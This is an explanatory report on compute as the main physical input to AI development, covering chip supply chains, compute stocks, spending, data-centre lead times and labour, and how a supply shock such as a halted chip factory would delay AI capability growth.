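# Compute as the main physical input to AI, and how supply shocks reach AI capability growth

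## What compute is and why AI forecasts rest on it

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train, study and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. The developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have multiplied their compute several times over in recent years, and their models have become more capable over the same period. The chips come from a small number of factories that take years to build, and an earthquake, a war or a shortage of an industrial gas could interrupt production. Anyone who forecasts AI progress from steadily growing compute is therefore also assuming that no such event will seriously disrupt those factories.

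AI progress also depends on data, skilled researchers and better methods. Forecasters rely on compute partly because they can count it, and partly because developers spend more on it than on anything else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, broke down the expenses of three developers. Using press reports of Anthropic's accounts, it estimates that compute made up about $6.8 billion of the company's $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. Compute made up 57% of expenses at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares.

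### FLOP and the size of a training run

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The two stand to each other as distance stands to speed, so the compute of a training run follows from four quantities:

compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × time in seconds

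Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest mostly while they wait for data, either from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, work with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, nearly a thousand trillion, for a common Nvidia chip, and with a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 such chips for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at 30%:

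10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run takes 24 million chip-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it costs $36–72 million.

A developer with half the chips can still finish the same training run by extending it to 200 days, or can recover some of the loss by raising utilisation. But utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and if a run takes years, competitors will have overtaken the model by the time it is finished. Sustained growth therefore has to come from more and faster chips, which is why a supply shock matters.

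### Chip output and compute stock

Chip output is the new AI chips made in a period, while the compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given date. The first is like a year's car production, and the second is like all the cars on the road. A forecaster who confuses them will badly overstate the effect of a factory shutdown.

Chips also differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2023 chip) that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Fewer were running, because a seller may record a sale well before the buyer has the chip in service. If that lag is one quarter, about 16 million were in use; if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. If all 16 million could work together, they would finish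 the 100-day run above in an hour and a half.

AI chips stay in use for years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the chips OpenAI rents as staying in its fleet for several years, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives its servers a useful life of six years. The stock of chips therefore includes several years of output, though most of it is new when the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, which on the sales count means it grew from roughly 7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million. If output had then stayed at 2025's level of about 13 million a year, the stock would still have grown by two thirds in 2026 and by another 40% in 2027. If output had stopped altogether, the stock would have stayed near 20 million, because the chips already installed would have kept working.

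### Training, experiments and inference

Developers put compute to three uses, and each bears on how fast capabilities grow.

The most familiar use of compute is the training run that produces a released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this run into two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model text, images and other data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, until it has broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. More compute in training allows a larger model, more data, or more practice at hard problems.

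Experiments take more compute than the final training run. Labs test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The shares of FLOP may be somewhat different, since experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a well-tuned final run. Even so, a forecaster who counts only published training runs misses most of the compute a shortage would affect, so research compute in a forecast needs to include both final runs and experiments.

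Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. It also contributes to capability. Recent models do better on hard problems when they work through intermediate steps before answering, which uses more compute. Post-training with rewards is also largely inference, because the model has to produce many attempts to be scored. Developers also run their own models internally to help with research, and they use the revenue from serving paying customers to buy more chips.

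The split between research and inference varies a good deal between companies and over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers, and estimates that 66% or more went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as one pool shared by all workloads. A developer with such a pool can choose which uses to cut in a shortage. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists the options as tighter limits on users,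 higher prices, less research, smaller models and a poorer product. Only some of these slow capability growth directly.

### Why more compute has gone with better models

Bengio and colleagues write that advances in AI capabilities over the past decade have come largely from larger training runs. Researchers call the pattern behind this a scaling law. Each time a developer multiplies training compute by a given factor, the model's error in predicting its data falls by a roughly constant proportion, provided model size and data grow to match. Steady progress therefore requires compute to keep multiplying each year, so forecasters give its growth as a factor instead of an amount. But a scaling law describes prediction error, which by itself doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do. Researchers, data and methods also improved over the same decade, so the historical association between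 compute and capabilities is strong evidence that compute matters but weaker evidence of how much.

More of the recent gains have come from post-training and from longer reasoning when models are used. This has changed where developers use compute, but they still need it and have kept adding to their supply. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
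|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | 4–5× | Trend of recent years; little data on closed models after early 2025 |
| Total compute used by OpenAI | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| World compute stock | about 3× | 2025 |
| New compute installed in the year | 2.7× | 2025 against 2024 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | about 1.7× | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 |

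The OpenAI row is the best documented because the company disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The training-run row is the least certain because the leading developers no longer publish enough to check it, though it agrees with the growth of OpenAI's total.

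Compute grows faster than spending because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending 70% more than the year before buys slightly more than twice the computing power. The tripling in 2025 was faster. If spending keeps growing at the same pace, a forecaster might reasonably expect the world's stock of compute to double or triple each year.

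OpenAI's compute also grew faster than the world's, so its share rose. It used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's stock and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They reach about 80% within five years. Well before then, their growth would depend closely on how many chips the world makes.

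### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. To put hardware and methods on one scale, forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer trains with four times the compute of the year before, and better methods make each FLOP go three times as far, effective compute has grown twelvefold. (The three is an invented number, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

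A chip shortage can slow both factors. It can slow the second because researchers often need a lot of compute to learn whether a method that works in a small model still works in a large one, and most research compute goes to experiments of this sort. Epoch AI points out that a shortage also gives developers a strong reason to look for methods that save compute, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has found several. How much a shortage slows the second factor is one of the least settled questions in the estimate.

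Distillation lets a developer obtain much of a stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost by training another model on its outputs. Bengio and colleagues point out that the method needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps followers catch up but cannot directly advance the frontier.

### From silicon to a running data centre, and the cost

An AI chip begins as a disc of silicon. A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, builds circuits on it to make a logic wafer, which provides the parts that calculate. Memory makers stack their own chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the logic with data fast enough to keep it calculating. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one AI chip. Server makers then mount the chips alongside ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment, and the operator installs the servers in a building with cooling and a very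 large supply of electricity. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months.

Spending on compute has become one of the largest investment programmes in the world. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, with $720–740 billion planned for the full year. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, also counts Oracle and the chip-rental company CoreWeave, and expects more than $800 billion in 2026 and possibly over $1 trillion in 2027 (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*). All these totals include some spending on things other than AI. Amazon's covers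 its shops and warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the quarter. For the United States alone, Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Most of the money goes on equipment. At Alphabet, servers and networking took about 65% of technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter, and data centres took the rest.

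Companies plan spending based on what they want to build, but suppliers cannot always deliver it on time. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, to about $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Money could also run short. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. This matters for forecasts of supply shocks because a shock's damage is measured against what would have happened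 otherwise. If spending was about to fall anyway, losing a month of chips does less damage than the trend suggests.

### The forecaster's question

Suppose something interrupts the supply of an input to AI for a known time. How much later do AI systems reach a given level of capability than they would have done? An estimate has to pass through five steps:

1. Find which inputs the disruption can reach: materials, factories, transport, buildings or power.
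2. Ask whether any of them is the binding input, the one whose supply sets the pace. CNAS judges that chip production took over this position from electric power in 2026.
3. Work out how much chip output is lost, after stocks, recycling and spare capacity have covered part of the gap.
4. Convert the lost output into a smaller compute stock, and decide which developers and which uses go short.
5. Convert the missing compute into a delay in capability, allowing for its effect on algorithmic progress.

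A halt in chip production affects annual output, the total stock of chips and AI capability by different amounts. Based on 2025 sales figures, and assuming chips were produced evenly through the year, a complete three-month halt would have removed a quarter of the year's output. The total stock in December would have been about a sixth smaller, a difference equal to two months of growth for a stock that triples every year. The delay in capability could be shorter than two months if developers protected their research compute, or longer if the halt also held back a faster generation of chips.

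## Which inputs to AI a physical disruption can reach

Developers combine five inputs to build an AI model: compute, researchers, data, money and algorithms, which are the methods and code that turn data and compute into a working model. A physical disruption, such as an earthquake, a fire, a blockade or the loss of a material, damages things, stops them working or keeps them from arriving. It can reach some inputs directly and others hardly at all. Five questions help to identify which inputs it can reach.

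| Question | Compute | Researchers | Data | Algorithms | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone copy it? | No | No, though they can teach | Yes, almost free | Yes, almost free | No, but companies can raise more |
| Can it move? | Chips can; factories and data centres cannot | Yes, where visas allow | Yes, over networks | Yes, over networks | Yes, quickly |
| Does it come from few places? | Yes, above all Taiwan | They train in many countries; few organisations employ them at the frontier | Public text does not; some specialist data does | Published methods do not; secret ones do | Partly: a few large companies and their investors |
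| How long does replacement take? | Months for chips, years for a factory | Months to hire, years to train | Hours from a copy, months to collect afresh | Hours from a copy; no fixed time to invent | Weeks to years, depending on investors |
| Does it wear out? | Yes, over several years | Slowly, as people leave or retire | No, though it dates | No, though better ones replace it | Spending uses it up |

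Inputs to AI that can be copied are the best protected from physical disruption. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a "copy problem" in which anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily share it again, even if the original site takes it down. This makes it hard for a government to keep a method secret, but it also protects datasets and code from fire or flood, because they survive as long as one copy does. A finished model is also a set of files, so a halt in chip production would leave existing AI systems as capable as they were, provided somebody has machines to run them on. Chips cannot be copied this way, so a factory has to make every replacement from scratch, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Researchers cannot be copied either, although they can pass on what they know.

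Companies can send data, algorithms and money abroad over networks, and they can ship finished chips. A developer that loses a data centre can rent capacity elsewhere if any is free. If a war threatened, a company could fly its researchers out, but it could not move its factories or data centres.

Compute also comes from fewer places than the other inputs. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. Installed chips are more spread out. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 data centres with more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. A fire at one such site would remove a small part of the compute stock, while an earthquake in Taiwan could stop most new supply.

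CNAS estimates that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, while Bengio and colleagues estimate three to five. Replacing a lost batch of chips takes less time if the factory is still standing, but the buyer has to wait behind other customers. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were already waiting months or years for large orders. A developer can hire an experienced researcher within months, but often from a competitor, which adds nobody to the field. Lost funding may return in weeks or take years. Even a developer with plenty of money cannot buy factory capacity that other customers have reserved under long-term contracts.

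Chips eventually fail, or become too slow to be worth the electricity they use, so their owners need new ones just to keep their stock from shrinking. Owners can delay replacing old chips. When memory ran short in 2026, Meta said it would keep some older data centres running beyond their planned life because it could not get new servers fast enough. Data and algorithms last indefinitely, although text goes out of date and a model gains less from each further pass over the same data. Developers also need a continuing flow of revenue and investment to cover their spending, and a disaster that frightens investors can interrupt that flow without damaging any equipment.

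### Why compute is easy to govern, and how far this makes it fragile

Sastry and colleagues also compared the inputs, but to find which one a government could use to monitor, steer or restrict AI development. They chose compute because they rated it high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. They rated data low on detectability and concentration, algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and researchers low on quantifiability. These ratings are judgements, but they largely agree with the answers in the table.

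Compute is fragile mainly because its supply is concentrated. This helps regulators, who can cover nearly all the supply with rules for a few companies, but it also means that losing a few sites in a disaster can stop nearly all production. Production is also inelastic, meaning that manufacturers cannot quickly increase output when buyers offer higher prices, so other factories cannot fill the gap. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not replace them during an ordinary shortage.

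Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Governments have found information much harder to control. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A power cut or a broken cable can also exclude users from a chip. Most AI development takes place on rented chips that developers reach over a network, so it depends on the owner, the network and the electricity supply.

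Detectability adds less to the risk. A large AI data centre covers as much ground as several football fields and draws a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. This helps an attacker choose a target but doesn't make the building more likely to flood.

Compute is easy to measure, though this does not make it fragile. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, and a forecaster can do the same to work out how much compute a disaster has destroyed. A loss of research talent would be harder to measure.

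*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares compute to oil and to steel production capacity, which were also scarce, controllable and concentrated. The steel comparison is more useful for estimating the effect of a shock. Installed chips keep working after new supplies are cut off, so the harm builds up gradually, whereas an oil blockade does serious harm as soon as reserves run out because oil is consumed in use.

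### Researchers, contractors and electricians

The other inputs are less safe than the table suggests, because all of them depend on people. Many researchers in the United States come from abroad and need visas to stay. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) quotes one American-based researcher who said that foreign students do "amazing work" on their doctorates and "then struggle to continue after graduation". A government can tighten visa rules much faster than a university can train replacements. A major earthquake in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could also injure staff and close offices without damaging most of the companies' chips, which are elsewhere. Staff who could still work might resume remotely fairly soon, but the field could take years to replace anyone it lost.

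Developers pay people to label examples and grade a model's answers, a market that Sastry and colleagues put at about $5 billion in 2023. Companies outsource much of this work to developing countries, where wages are lower, and a conflict or network failure there could interrupt it. Data already delivered would survive, and contractors in other countries could take over much of the routine labelling, but experts in narrow fields would be harder to replace.

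Building data centres also takes skilled labour, and the United States is short of electricians and other skilled construction workers. Data centre projects can usually outbid local employers for them. IT之家's *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人*, a Chinese article relaying a CNBC report, says that an electrical firm in Abilene, Texas, lost 42 workers in one day. A local electrician said the data centres paid at least three times what he could offer. According to Gadget Review's *Texas Data Centers Are Stealing Electricians From Homebuilders*, he had lost people he had trained for eight years and was hiring teenagers with no experience.

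So far, other builders have borne much of the shortage. A housebuilder in Abilene told The Texas Tribune that his houses were taking two months longer to build than before the data centres came. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) also reports rising wages and higher costs for homes and businesses. Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures* reports that building costs rose by more than 7% in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9% nationally.

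The evidence that worker shortages are delaying data centres themselves is less clear. Gadget Review quotes Brad Smith of Microsoft calling the shortage of electricians "the No. 1 problem" slowing the company's data centre expansion. It also reports that Oracle moved some completion dates from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labour shortages, though Oracle disputed this account. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, from June 2026, treats delay only as a future possibility. Later in the year, The Week's *Data centers* listed worker shortages alongside missing gas turbines, limited grid connections, slow permits and local opposition. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much of any delay comes from labour.

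National figures on worker shortages also need care. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade association, estimates that the construction industry needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) points out that this covers all construction in the country. Gadget Review gives a similar figure, about 340,000 unfilled positions, for the data centre industry alone, which looks far too high compared with the total for all construction.

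Once a data centre opens, it needs technicians. In a survey described in TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, 53% of operators said they had trouble filling jobs, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors.

This labour shortage is a continuing strain rather than a sudden shock like an earthquake, but it affects how much damage a shock does. A hurricane that wrecked a data centre would also damage houses, hospitals and power lines, which would all need electricians, so rebuilding would take longer than it would with workers to spare. An epidemic among construction crews, many of whom live in camps and temporary housing, could halt a project even if no chips were damaged. But workers can move to another site far more easily than a half-built data centre can. Companies are also trying to train more workers. Meta, for instance,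 is working with the trade association on a $115 million programme.

### Do people, data or ideas limit progress more than chips?

Some researchers think that forecasters give compute too much weight. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined this view in a survey published in 2023. CSET listed about 27,000 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, along with 3,900 people in technical AI jobs. In mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, it received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked at universities and 29% in industry.

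In a survey reported by Gelles and colleagues, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of the most significant project they had worked on in the past five years. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would buy compute. Researchers also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

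While 59% of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade of AI progress, only 40% expected it to drive progress in the next. The share for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%. *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, relays a warning from CSET that self-interest may have influenced these predictions.

The survey is good evidence about the typical AI researcher of 2022, but weaker evidence about the companies building the most capable models in 2026, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and changed their plans more often when they could not. Even across the whole sample, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress towards more general models, but say this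 affects a small minority of researchers. Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, argued in an opinion article that policy should serve the whole field and "not just … a few important but anomalous language models", but a forecast of frontier capabilities is mostly about those models.

Another argument is that developers will run out of text before chips. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, allowing for quality and for training on the same text more than once. If the trends of that time continued, developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained each model on unusually large amounts of text for its size. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% confidence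 interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues give a much lower figure of around 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and say that some training datasets are already close to that size.

Elon Musk has said that AI has exhausted all human training data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects this framing and notes that almost all large models have learned from the public web. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. Developers can use images and video, which hold far more tokens than text but less meaning per token, or have models generate new examples. Generating examples works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Where nobody can check them, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.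 A comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, an undated forum post, says that people at Epoch AI expected data to be a smaller obstacle than compute. The comment describes this view as more intuition than rigorous research.

Generating and checking training examples takes a lot of compute, so a shortage of human text could make developers more dependent on chips. The limit on text differs from a supply shock because it tightens gradually as models grow, and a physical disruption such as an earthquake would not suddenly make it worse.

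The TechSpot article *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers. In the survey, 76% thought that adding compute and data to current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass human thinking. This result challenges the idea that scale alone is enough, but someone who doubts that scaling will produce AGI can still expect next year's models to be worse if developers have fewer chips.

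Ideas have also contributed to AI progress. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about three each year, though the factor could be anywhere from two to six. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as scaling laws predicted, which they take as a sign that greater scale may not always bring proportionate economic value.

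Developers still seem to want more compute than they can get. CNAS found that by 2026 renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, even though newer chips were available. TSMC also reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more manufacturing capacity. Much of this demand may come from serving customers, but the high prices are still evidence against the idea that frontier developers have all the compute they can use. It remains disputed how far better ideas or AI labour could make up for missing chips.

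### The most important input and the most exposed one

The argument about what limits progress is easy to confuse with a different one about what a disaster can reach. An input is important if progress slows a lot when there is less of it. It is exposed if a physical event can remove a large part of it for a long time. Compute may well be both, but evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. The damage depends on the two together:

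slowdown in progress ≈ share of the input lost × slowdown for each 1% lost

An earthquake could slow AI progress mainly by reducing compute, even if researchers matter twice as much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing 1% of researchers slows progress by 0.6% and losing 1% of compute slows it by 0.3%. Suppose also that the earthquake leaves developers with 1% fewer researchers and 20% less compute than they would otherwise have had. The loss of compute then slows progress by about 6%, ten times the 0.6% from the loss of researchers.

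A forecaster who merges the two claims can underestimate or overestimate the slowdown. Concluding from the CSET survey that chip shortages hardly matter would miss nearly all of it. A forecaster who sees how exposed chips are to disruption and assumes that progress depends on them alone might predict a slowdown of 20%, which is more than three times too large.

Compute growth can slow because investors lose confidence, even while chip factories work normally. Bengio and colleagues think chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030 if investment continues, and they name doubt about future investment as a major reason why AI progress is hard to predict. Forecasters who see compute as the most important input to AI can miss this risk if they consider only damage to the factories, such as from an earthquake or a war in Taiwan.

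## The parts a working AI data centre needs, and how long each takes to add

A working AI data centre needs chips, servers, a building and electricity. Each has its own lead time, which is the time from deciding to add capacity to having usable output. Lead time is usually much longer than an existing factory takes to make another batch.

The parts appear below in order of production, with the position in late 2026.

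| Part | Who makes it | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML alone | Orders already run into 2028 |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | 2–4 years for a new factory, about 2 to re-equip an old one |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About 2 years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Roughly a year |
| Substrates | Specialist firms, mostly in East Asia | Varies by supplier and design |
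| Servers and networking | Many assemblers, using chips from a few designers | About half a year for a large order |
| Building and cooling | Many contractors | 8 months to 2 years, up to 5 for the largest sites |
| Transformers | Large electrical equipment firms | Varies with size |
| Grid connection | The local utility | Depends on the queue and the local network |
| On-site generation | Three makers of the largest gas turbines, about a dozen of other gas generators | 2–3 years for a large plant, often less for small engines |

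### From lithography machine to finished chip

Chip factories, or fabs, use light to form circuit patterns on silicon. A machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the fab etches or deposits material to match, and the process repeats for the next layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in a March 2026 interview (*Dylan Patel*) that a 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 layers, of which 20 need EUV. TSMC makes the latest AI chips with this 3-nanometre process, which is its most advanced after the new 2-nanometre one.

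An EUV machine costs $300–400 million. Inside it, lasers hit falling droplets of tin, which give off extreme ultraviolet light, and extremely precise mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss direct that light onto the wafer. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Few people have the skills to build the parts, so ASML and its suppliers cannot expand quickly just by hiring.

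ASML plans to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Its plans imply about 85 in 2027 and perhaps 110 in 2028. ASML expects even this output to fall short of demand, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Chipmakers can get a little more capacity sooner by upgrading the machines they own. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 for the current one.

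Logic wafers take longest to add because fabs are so hard to build. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a fab replaces all the air in its clean rooms every three seconds. TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way worldwide, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report of the company's October earnings call. TSMC has finished the building for one of them, the second Arizona fab, and is installing the machines. It expects to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) reports that new 3-nanometre fabs should start production in southern Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, and in Japan in 2028. Customers have reserved all the output of a fourth Arizona fab, although CNAS found in May that TSMC had not broken ground on it.

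Patel estimates that one HBM stack of the latest type moves about 2.5 terabytes of data a second. Ordinary memory taking up the same length of the chip's edge would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, leaving the logic idle much of the time. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to CNAS. The three manufacturers lost money in 2023 and put off building new fabs, so Patel expects no substantial new factory space until late 2027 or 2028. Micron partly shortened its wait by buying an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

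In advanced packaging, TSMC places the logic and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity much faster than it can build fabs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the same dataset puts capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The industry analysts it draws on expect 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. This growth suggests that new lines take about a year to add, although TSMC still cannot meet all the demand.

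The interposer sits on a substrate, a small multilayer board that brings power to the chip and spreads the interposer's tiny connections out to the wider spacing of an ordinary circuit board. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, which Epoch AI believes included substrates and a lot of HBM, so a brief interruption at a substrate maker might not stop packaging immediately.

Production is fairly quick once all the parts are available. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

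### From chip to working data centre

Server makers mount the chips in racks. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws 120–140 kilowatts, according to Patel. It also needs ordinary processors, power supplies, cooling plates, and many connectors and cables. Networking equipment links the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model, and accounts for 15–20% of a cluster's cost. A shortage of a cheap connector could in principle delay an expensive rack, but more companies can make connectors than can make leading-edge chips.

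A buyer then has to get the equipment running. Some cloud companies take six months to deploy their chips, while others need far less. Patel says about 15% of newly installed chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation need attention. Some only need to be plugged in again, but others go back to Nvidia or one of its partners for replacement.

The building provides power and removes heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, which cooling systems carry away with liquid or air. These systems need a lot of pipework, and plumbers are in short supply, as are electricians. A data centre typically takes one to two years to build, though Amazon has finished some in eight months. Build times for very large sites vary more. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the developer Crusoe aimed to have 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, two years after it began construction, while Meta's Hyperion site,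 with more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take four to five years. Contractors build such sites in phases, so the first buildings can open long before the last. Companies are also having factories assemble whole rows of racks, with their power and cooling equipment, to reduce work on site.

Transformers reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to levels the site can use. Each large site needs them built to its own specification, so a project's own delivery date is more useful to a forecaster than an industry average. Epoch AI's lead-time estimate leaves out transformers, substrates and grid connections.

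Before connecting a data centre to the grid, the local utility has to check whether its network can carry the load, and it may have to build new lines. Applicants often join a long queue. A developer that cannot wait can generate electricity on site, usually from gas. GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens make the large, efficient gas turbines, and Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, though Epoch AI expects those built for AI to take two to three.

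### One gigawatt, counted in parts

A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. The calculation below shows roughly what it takes to fill such a data centre with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip the company was selling in large numbers by late 2025. The one gigawatt covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
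|---|---|---|
| Power for the servers | The site uses 25% more than its servers draw | 800 megawatts |
| Racks | 130 kilowatts each | 6,150 |
| Working AI chips | 72 per rack | 443,000 |
| Packages started | 95% survive packaging | 466,000 |
| HBM stacks | 8 stacks of 36 gigabytes per package | 3.7 million |
| Logic wafers | 2 pieces of logic per package, 60 per wafer, 70% of them good | 22,000 |
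| Packaging wafers | 16 packages per wafer | 29,000 |

Patel puts the overhead for cooling and losses at 20–30%. Epoch AI gives the B300's memory as 288 gigabytes, which makes eight stacks of 36 gigabytes. The number of logic pieces per wafer follows from their size, about 800 square millimetres each. The number of packages follows from the size of the interposer, about 52 by 55 millimetres, which holds two logic pieces and eight memory stacks.

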